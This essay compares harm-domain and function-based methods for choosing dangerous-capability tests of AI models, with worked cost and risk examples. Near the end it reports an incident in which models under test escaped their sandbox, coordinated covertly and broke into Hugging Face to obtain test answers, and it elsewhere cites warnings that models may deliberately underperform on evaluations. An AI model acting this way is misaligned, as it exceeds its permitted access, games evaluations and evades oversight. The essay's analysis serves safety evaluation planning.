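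Suppose the epidemic would directly remove 5% of every function's output for a year. The marginal loss is then 0.0085 × 0.05 in each of the four functions, and the score is about 0.003. A capability that affects only electricity would have to add more than nine hours of nationwide blackout in an average year to score as much. This is roughly equivalent to one blackout like Spain's in 2025 every year, since supply there returned gradually over about 18 hours.

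A function model therefore still gives biology a very high priority. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) reaches a compatible conclusion from experience with dangerous life sciences research. It argues that biological tests should prioritize capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as a pandemic.

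The score counts a death only as the loss of the services that person would have provided. Righetti's estimate implies about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, but the score would be the same if those people had just been off work for as long as it took to replace them. A tester should record expected deaths in a separate column instead of converting them into lost electricity or payments.

### The value of a test

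A very dangerous capability may not be worth testing again. *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, explains that information has no value if it would not change the decision. A test's rough value is therefore the harm score multiplied by the chance that the result changes a decision.

| Capability | Harm score | Chance that the result changes a decision | Value of the test |
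|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.085 | 0.1 | 0.0085 |
| B | 0.080 | 0.3 | 0.024 |
| C | 0.068 | 0.5 | 0.034 |

C now comes first, although it had the lowest harm score. This could happen if the developer already has strong evidence about A and has decided to add safeguards, while nobody has tested for C. The multiplication assumes that a changed decision would prevent all of the harm. If new safeguards would stop only half of it, the tester should halve the value.

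A test tends to be most useful when the developer is close to undecided. *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* (Bickel, 2008) describes several proofs of this under particular assumptions. For example, suppose safeguards cost 10 units and prevent all harm, while releasing a dangerous model without them costs 50. Without a test, the developer chooses whichever option has the lower expected cost. With a perfect test, it adds safeguards only if the model is dangerous.

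| Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |

At 20%, adding safeguards and leaving them out have the same expected cost, so the test is worth the most. At 90%, the developer should probably skip the test and add the safeguards. Real tests are sometimes wrong, so they are worth less than these figures.

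A biology experiment shows how much a good test can change people's estimates of risk. The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with or without AI models. The success rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, which was not a significant difference. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports how experts and forecasters estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 before and after they learned the result. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 did not change them.

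The value of that result depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards when the annual risk is above 0.25%. A fall from 0.3% to 0.2% would mean it no longer required them. If its limit were 1%, the result would make no difference, and even a much more worrying result wouldn't either. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and the median estimate of outbreak risk rose only to 0.7%, still below that limit.

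A test may have a low chance of changing a decision because the developer has already acted, or because the developer would release the model whatever the test found. In the second case, the problem lies in how the developer makes decisions, and the tester should report that instead of moving on to the next candidate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns that other priorities may override accurate results.

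A developer may also lack the staff to act on test results. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company that received new findings about its AI agents every fortnight but changed the live system only three times in five months. The company may have had too few people to make repairs, or it may have had a policy of releasing many changes together. If it had too few people, paying for more repairs would have helped it more than paying for more tests.

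Cost can change the order again. If the test for C costs twice as much as the test for B, C yields 0.017 of value per unit of cost and B yields 0.024, so B ranks higher. A tester with a fixed budget should rank candidates by value per unit of cost, then check that the chosen set fits the budget.

### Where the inputs come from

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of data for models of AI risk: expert judgement, past incidents and experiments. Nobody has settled how best to combine them.

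Pichler and colleagues give an example of how experts can estimate the dependence coefficients. Thirty industry analysts judged whether an industry could keep producing for two months without a particular input. They scored the input 1 if it was critical, 0 if it was not, and 0.5 if it was in between. A steel mill, for example, can't work without iron but can manage without the restaurants that feed its staff.

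In May 2020, Pichler and colleagues used these answers in a model and predicted that British output in the second quarter would be 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The official estimate was later 22.1%, while the Bank of England had forecast 30%. Predictions for individual industries were less accurate, with an average error of about 14 percentage points, and ranking functions requires accuracy at the industry level. A tester could use the same survey for critical functions but should ask about an hour, a day and a week instead of two months, which is too long to distinguish electricity from fuel.

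Marginal losses are harder to estimate because experts have to imagine what attackers would do with a new model. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first estimate the risk without AI. They then ask experts how each part of an attack would change if a model could solve test tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts revise their estimates after a discussion, as in a Delphi study. For each quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

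Collecting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. For the cyberattack study, Murray's team asked 43 experts to take part, and nine agreed. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates to cover just one of the nine attack scenarios. The team used AI models to simulate experts for the other eight. On the scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the resulting estimates of total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Simulated experts may therefore be useful for estimating probabilities, but testers should ask people about quantities.

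A panel for electricity should probably include good forecasters as well as grid engineers. Before the Active Site trial, virologists gave a median forecast of 40% success for novices with AI, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave 16%. Both were too high, but the superforecasters were much closer to the actual rate of 5.2%.

Incident data can make these judgements more realistic. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cyberattack, where experts can consult decades of incident records, with biological attack, where they have to reason about events that have not happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that even cyber records rarely show whether AI contributed. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to find recent attacks without it for comparison, so it would help if developers and governments saved data on attacks without AI now.

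New estimates can start from earlier test results. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to convert results on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, into the chance that an attack would succeed. They estimated 30 to 35% with the models of the time, and 40 to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The second range is wider because no such model existed yet.

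Separate studies of biological risk give fairly similar marginal estimates. Righetti's figures imply an increase of about 0.85 percentage points a year. The experts and forecasters who reviewed that work gave a median estimate of 0.5 points, though they may have anchored on Righetti's numbers. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median among 46 specialists rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, or 1.2 points. The studies covered different capabilities and somewhat different epidemics, so the agreement is rough, but testers still have a better starting point here than for most functions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cautions that researchers have done little to establish how far such expert estimates can be trusted for advanced AI.

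### Showing the uncertainty

A single score doesn't show how unsure the experts were. Murray and colleagues deal with this by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for every input from the range the experts gave and calculates the result. A tester can then report how often each candidate ranks first.

In the constructed example, suppose the dependence of communications on electricity is equally likely to take any value from 0.25 to 0.75. A's score then ranges from 0.067 to 0.105, while B's stays at 0.080. A comes first in 63% of cases and B in 37%. Reporting these percentages describes the evidence more accurately than reporting only that A is first. When the candidates are ranked by the value of the test instead, C comes first in every case, provided the chances of changing a decision are right.

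Actual estimates can have very wide ranges. Righetti's central estimate of the annual epidemic risk with AI is 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers from their cyberattack study to make decisions.

Averages also hide rare disasters. A guaranteed loss of 1% and a 1% chance of losing everything have the same marginal loss, even though the second could be far worse for a country. Murray's team recommends modelling such extremes separately. A tester could add a column for the worst loss experts consider plausible, next to the one for deaths.

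### Signs that a score is wrong

The easiest scoring error to see is saturation, where many candidates reach the maximum score. Scores saturate when they count the functions that a failure can reach, as CISA's pipeline pilot showed, or when they rely on a benchmark that models can solve completely. Murray and colleagues therefore choose only benchmarks on which the best models score well below the maximum. In October 2025, the best model in their comparison solved 55% of Cybench. Estimates tied to such a benchmark may soon become outdated, since OpenAI's Astra later scored 100% on a different public cyberattack benchmark.

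Another warning sign is that the order in the example depends almost entirely on one input, a guess about how likely each test is to change the developer's decision. The harm scores of A, B and C differ by at most 25%, but these chances differ by a factor of five. If all three chances were 0.3, the order would return to A, B, C. A tester who wanted to improve the ranking should therefore interview the people who make release decisions before refining any dependence weights.

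Correlated inputs are harder to notice. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and Jackson and colleagues say most current models assume that none are. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. If the same skill decides all three, the attack succeeds 50% of the time. A tester should therefore ask which inputs would rise together if an AI system improved at one thing, such as reading technical manuals.

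An analyst can count cascades twice if the data already include them. The 22.1% fall in British output, for example, included both the direct and knock-on effects of the lockdown. In the four-function example, cascades turn a direct loss of 0.05 in every function into an average total loss of 0.089. An analyst who mistook that average for the direct loss would calculate a score of 0.63 instead of 0.355.

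Scoring can also count the same fact twice. If A and C both depend on a model's ability to find flaws in control software, one test may cover much of both, so adding their values would exaggerate the benefit of running two tests. If a function has no owner, anybody may be less likely to act on a result, but a tester who has already lowered that probability should not also lower the harm score for the same reason.

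Users can check the estimates against later events. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold and the yearly figures show no change, they have good reason to review the model. Published estimates of damage differ widely between sources, which complicates the comparison.

A tester can check the reviewers much sooner. Murray and colleagues altered three of the 12 probabilities in a cyberattack model, rewrote the reasons given for them to match, and sent all 12 to an expert for review. The expert objected to all three altered probabilities. One reviewer is a small sample, but the check takes little work to repeat. A tester could hide a few wrong coefficients in a list for grid engineers to review. If the engineers accepted those, their approval of the other coefficients would be weak evidence that the others were right.

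## Does a function-based choice beat a list of harm domains?

A developer that already tests for biological weapons and cyberattack needs a good reason to also model electricity and payments. Nobody has directly compared the two ways of choosing tests, so the case for each relies on argument, related studies and a few incidents.

### The case for harm domains

Harm domains lead testers directly to the ways very many people could die. A tester who starts from biological weapons thinks of a pandemic immediately, while one who starts from 55 functions gets there only by asking what could keep staff away from all of them at once. The resulting score also counts a death only as lost work. Supporters of the function-based approach can reply that it still ranks a pandemic far above an attack on a single function, but somebody first has to list the pandemic as a candidate, probably because biologists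 had warned about it.

Biology also offers the best example of how to choose tests within a domain. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025; preprint 2024), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues start from 13 kinds of experiment that American policy already treats as risky. They match each one to things an AI model might do, then give priority to the four kinds that involve pathogens with pandemic potential. The other nine, which include making toxins more poisonous, come second. Unlike a toxin, an infection can keep spreading beyond the people first exposed. Ordinary laboratory safety, by contrast, gives more attention to small, frequent accidents.

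Testers who rank capabilities by consequence alone might spend years looking for abilities that no model has. Of the AI capabilities that Pannu and colleagues gave as examples, scientists had fully demonstrated only one by 2025.

Pannu and colleagues also advise against building tests around a list of named pathogens. Such lists are easy to follow but adapt poorly to new technology and can make people feel safer than they are. The same criticism applies to a list of functions, since a tester who has checked all 55 may stop looking. The list of functions is safer to use for finding capabilities than for measuring how complete the testing is.

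Domains also have established groups of experts. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tasks for AI agents, drew on advice from specialists at the research organisation SecureBio. It found that models already match or exceed experts on some tasks, and major AI companies use this kind of testing before release. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes using the capabilities that Pannu and colleagues identified to decide which biological models need an early review of their risks and benefits.

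These experts have also measured where the remaining barriers are. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But novices in the Active Site trial did no better in the laboratory with AI than without it. Grid engineers know their systems just as well, but fewer of them seem to have a role in an AI company's release decisions. That could change, so this difference is a weaker argument for harm domains than their focus on mass death.

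A short list of domains also needs few thresholds. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, uses two for chemical and biological risk. One covers medium-impact weapons held by people with low or moderate skill, and the other covers high-impact biological weapons held by highly skilled people. A company's board can discuss two thresholds properly but would struggle with 55. But even two thresholds can be unclear. Meta's differ in both the weapon and the attacker, so the reader has to infer where a novice with a high-impact weapon belongs. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had trouble deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold.

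Finally, European law already uses harm domains. A developer that signs the EU Code of Practice has to assess the Code's four named risks, whatever a function model shows. Kolt and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk for largely leaving out how risks cascade through connected systems. But the Code also requires developers to look for further risks, so they could use a function list in addition to the four named risks.

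### The case for functions

Teams that each work on one domain may miss harm that arises when two threats coincide. In a hypothetical region with 100 hospital beds and 80 patients, an epidemic that adds 15 patients would leave five beds free, and so would a cyberattack that closes 15 beds. If both happened in the same week, ten patients would have no bed. The biology team and the cyber team could each report correctly that the hospitals would cope, but someone who started by asking what could disrupt medical care would consider both threats together.

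Biologists do study combinations, but of tools within their own domain. *From capability uplift to capability governance* describes AI for biology as a stack of layers, such as data and models, and examines whether joining them produces new speed, scale, access or autonomy. The hospital example involves two domains. It also shows a weakness in the function score, which adds losses together. Each threat alone causes no loss of care, so the score for the pair would be zero too. The tester would have to notice the combination and estimate its effect separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes compound failures of this kind but does not claim that they are more likely than a single direct blow.

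Starting from functions also helps testers notice possible accidents. In an example from Kolt and colleagues, a faulty AI system at a wastewater plant discharges untreated sewage, which harms people's health and marine life. This requires no attacker and no dangerous skill. Testers would probably think of it if they started from wastewater treatment, but not if they started from weapons.

A defender of domain lists could fairly say that product safety rules and the plant's own engineers should deal with a faulty system. That is a good answer for one plant, but it is less convincing if hundreds of plants use the same model, because no plant's engineers are responsible for it. Domain lists are most likely to miss this dependence on AI itself, although finding it may lead to a survey of customers instead of a new capability test.

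The last argument for functions concerns small harms that spread or accumulate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a route to catastrophe in which small disruptions gradually weaken society until one event triggers a collapse. Developers who compare each model with a high threshold for severe harm may dismiss each of these disruptions.

How much this matters depends on the threshold. The CrowdStrike failure was costly enough to exceed California's financial threshold but fell far short of the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Models of cascades are also too inaccurate to show that a modest failure would grow a hundredfold. The argument is therefore stronger for a government that worries about billion-dollar disruptions than for a developer that worries mainly about mass death.

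### Capabilities that threaten no function at first

An AI model that automates AI research would not at first disrupt any of the 55 functions. It would make one of them, research and development, work better, so that function's inoperability would stay at zero. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain that this capability is still dangerous because AI might improve too fast for human evaluators to keep up, and because people who no longer took a meaningful part in the research might not know which capabilities to test for. Automated research could therefore undermine every other test, regardless of how the developer chose it.

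A model that escapes its developer's control may not stop any service at first either. Barnett and Thiergart warn that such a model might deliberately do badly in tests, and that training it or using it inside the company could be dangerous before anyone considers releasing it. A tester could add "keeping AI systems under human control" to the list of functions, since society needs that done continuously, but this would only copy an entry from the domain list. Domains are therefore the better starting point for both capabilities.

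Whichever list a developer uses, a low score may still understate what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one class of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A function list may help evaluators think of more threats, but it wouldn't have corrected that low score.

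### Disasters without recovery

Governments wrote their function lists for disruptions from which a country recovers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* considers three outcomes without recovery: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of people's influence over their future. It argues that even a widespread failure of infrastructure is not enough to establish any of the three, because people live in many places, depend on infrastructure to different degrees and can adapt. To show that a blackout could end in extinction, one has to explain why nobody would survive. Showing that a collapse is permanent takes more evidence than a long delay in rebuilding.

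The article divides the probability of a lasting catastrophe into two parts:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

C is a civilisation-scale disaster and E is any of the three lasting outcomes. Q is the probability of avoiding all three if the disaster happens. The last term covers a lasting outcome that occurs without such a disaster, for example through a gradual loss of influence.

The article gives no numerical estimates, but an example with invented numbers shows why Q matters. Suppose a collapse of the electricity grid has a probability of 10%, and people would avoid a lasting outcome 99.9% of the time. Its contribution to the risk of a lasting catastrophe is 0.10 × 0.001, or 0.0001. If an engineered pandemic has a probability of 1%, but people would avoid a lasting outcome 95% of the time, its contribution is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. The pandemic contributes five times as much to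 the risk, even though the grid collapse is ten times as likely. A function model can help estimate P(C), but CISA's list is of almost no help in estimating Q.

A list written for lasting catastrophe would start from different systems. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle and colleagues define a critical system as one whose disturbance could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. They classify each catastrophe by the critical systems it damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. Their systems range from the physical conditions for life, through cells and bodies, to food, health care and utilities. Most of CISA's functions belong with food, health care and utilities, the level that helps keep the population at its present size.

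Avin and colleagues placed eight scenarios in a grid of critical systems and ways of spreading. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war have different causes, but each could block sunlight and ruin harvests, so a way to produce food without sunlight would help in all three. This is good evidence that starting from what is threatened can reveal protections that specialists in one threat might overlook. It is weaker evidence about AI tests, because the grid includes weaponised AI as a single scenario and doesn't divide it into capabilities.

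### Functions that people gradually hand over

People might also lose control while every function keeps running. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy.

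Kulveit and colleagues expect this to change if AI can do most work more cheaply than people, even without a sudden jump in what AI can do. Firms that insist on human workers and close human oversight would lose business to firms that don't. Less money would reach people through wages, so companies would have less reason to produce what people want. A state that could tax AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make these changes harder to stop.

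In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account leaves out conflict and collective action. The account includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, although people have often resisted new technologies or changed how they are used. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by arguing that the political and cultural means of resistance would weaken too. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would go unopposed, but no way to estimate how effective the opposition would be. Jedlička also thinks that the expectation of advanced AI could cause the most serious disruption, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank.

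Neither basis for choosing tests deals well with a gradual handover to AI. An analyst who measured lost output would record zero every year, and a developer might never see a model cross a capability threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would have to happen later, as society adopts AI and tries to meet the needs of the people AI displaces.

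A function list could still help if analysts measured something other than output. For example, an electricity company could practise running without AI for two days each year and record how much of its normal output the staff could maintain. If that fell from 95% to 40% over five years, the company would have become much more dependent on AI, even if customers had noticed no change. Analysts should also ask who can change the AI system's objectives or overrule its decisions, because people can keep meaningful influence without doing every task themselves. A list of harm domains has no obvious place to record this information.

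### Three comparisons that could settle the question

Researchers could compare domains and functions in at least three ways. There is no published study that does any of them for AI tests.

The tester makes a table with functions down the side and harm domains across the top, then looks for ways each domain could damage each function. The entries below are made up for illustration.

| Function | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Manipulation | Error by an AI system |
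|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribute electricity | Control-room staff fall ill | An intruder disconnects customers | Staff obey a faked order | A model sets protection wrongly |
| Provide payments | Too few staff can work | An intruder corrupts records | A rumour starts a bank run | A fraud filter blocks valid payments |
| Supply water | Too few staff can work | An intruder stops the pumps | A false warning stops people drinking safe water | A model gives the wrong treatment setting |
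| Provide medical care | Patients exceed the available beds | Staff cannot open records | False advice keeps patients away | A model gives the wrong patients priority |

The tester then writes the existing tests into the table. CritBench, for example, covers part of the cell for cyberattacks on electricity distribution. A cell with a plausible route to harm but no test is a gap. With 55 functions and five domains, the full table would have 275 cells, many of them unimportant. The table would support choosing tests by function only if at least one gap led to a test more useful than one the developer already runs.

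Avin and colleagues' grid is the closest precedent. They suggest using it to find neglected scenarios, but warn that even searching the whole grid would not rule out surprises. They also found it difficult to add failures of prevention as a third dimension, because each scenario then splits into many more specific ones. An AI tester who wanted to include every model, attacker and safeguard would have the same difficulty.

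To compare the two methods, two teams each choose ten tests, one team working from harm domains and the other from the functions society depends on. Both have the same budget and see only documents published before a fixed date. Independent scorers then list incidents that happened after that date and decide which ones each team's tests would have helped to prevent.

The scorers would have to define a match before seeing the choices. Otherwise, almost any computer incident could count as a success for a test called "cyber". They would also need many incidents. Suppose only eight distinguish the teams, and six of those favour the team that used functions. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would still happen 29% of the time.

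Scoring on past incidents also favours tests for common harms over tests for rare disasters. A biological test would score nothing if no epidemic happened during the study, even though it may be very valuable. A fair study would report expected harm from rare events separately, although that part would depend on judgement. The team members may also remember what happened after the fixed date. Older AI models whose training data end before that date could be given the task instead.

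Several independent panels each pick the best ten tests from the same 40 candidates. Half the panels work from a list of harm domains and half from a list of functions. Two panels choosing at random would share 2.5 tests on average, so if two function panels share only three, their choices depend more on who is on the panel than on the function list. If two domain panels share eight, developers can at least expect consistent choices from the domain list.

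Agreement among domain experts would not show that their choices were right, because they have read many of the same company frameworks and might share a blind spot. The study of raters would be the cheapest of the three and could rule out an unreliable method, but only the comparison with later incidents would test whether either method identifies the capabilities that matter.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

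We can try the second comparison on a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had broken in during an internal test of their cyber capabilities. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had given them no direct internet access. The models found an unknown flaw in the software they used to install packages, exploited it to reach the internet, and worked out that Hugging Face might hold the test answers. They then broke into its systems to get them.

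METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The damage to services was small by comparison. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intrusion reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

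Suppose both teams had chosen their tests on 1 June 2026. The domain team would have chosen the right capability, since OpenAI was already testing for it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also listed loss of control, but as a separate risk, and the harm came from the two combined. CSIS calls the incident an early example of dangerous capabilities and loss of control multiplying the risk. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a test that informed only release decisions would have come too late.

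The function team would probably have done worse. CISA's list would not have pointed specifically to Hugging Face or to CrowdStrike, since both fall under its broad entry for information technology. A careful team might have noticed how many developers download models from Hugging Face and asked what would happen if an intruder altered them. That question is useful, but it concerns a different failure. If the scorers weighted incidents by lost services, this incident would hardly count for either team, even though OpenAI called it unprecedented.

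Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. According to CSIS, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat weeks before the attack. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, and the agents recreated their communication channel within days. An outside team would not have known this, and people inside the company would have had to recognise its importance without knowing what came next. We also know about the incident only because somebody detected and disclosed it. It counts slightly in favour of harm domains, but one famous case can't show which method is generally better.

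### Domains for thresholds, functions for gaps

There is not yet enough reason to replace harm domains with a function list. Domains deal better with mass death and loss of control, while functions are more likely to reveal combined threats, accidents and growing dependence on AI. A developer can use both as follows, though nobody has tried this proposal in full.

1. Keep the existing domains and let their thresholds decide which safeguards a model needs.
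2. Once a year, go through the function list and ask how a model could contribute to each failure as an attacker's tool, as an operator or as a shared supplier.
3. Match each plausible route to an existing test, and record the routes that have none.
4. Send each gap to somebody who can deal with it, whether that is the developer, a regulator or an operator.
5. Build a new test only if it offers more value for its cost than the weakest test in the current set.

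Here the developer uses the list to find gaps, so it doesn't have to trust a precise ranking of functions, which small changes in the inputs can reverse. Asking about three roles for each of 55 functions makes 165 questions. If three reviewers each spent half an hour on every question, the audit would take about 250 hours, or a little over six weeks of one person's time. This estimate doesn't include building any new tests.

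A government could share this work among developers. CSIS recommends that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with CISA, several federal departments and outside experts to design tests for particular kinds of attacker. The same group could maintain the function audit and would have better access to operators than one AI company.

The main objection is that the audit would add cost without changing decisions. OpenAI had already concluded that Astra reached its Critical threshold for cyberattack. If the resulting safeguards block help with hacking substations as well as banks, the company may learn nothing it needs from a separate substation test. This objection is probably weakest for gaps involving faulty AI systems and shared suppliers, but other organisations would have to act on many of those. A developer might reasonably leave that part of the audit to a government.

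A developer can check whether the objection is right by writing down its planned tests and safeguards before the audit and counting afterwards how many it changed. It should also secretly remove one domain, such as cyberattack, from the list of existing tests it gives the reviewers. If the reviewers missed such a large gap, the developer could not trust them to find smaller ones. If they found it but nothing else of value two years in a row, the developer would do better to spend the six weeks on another test.
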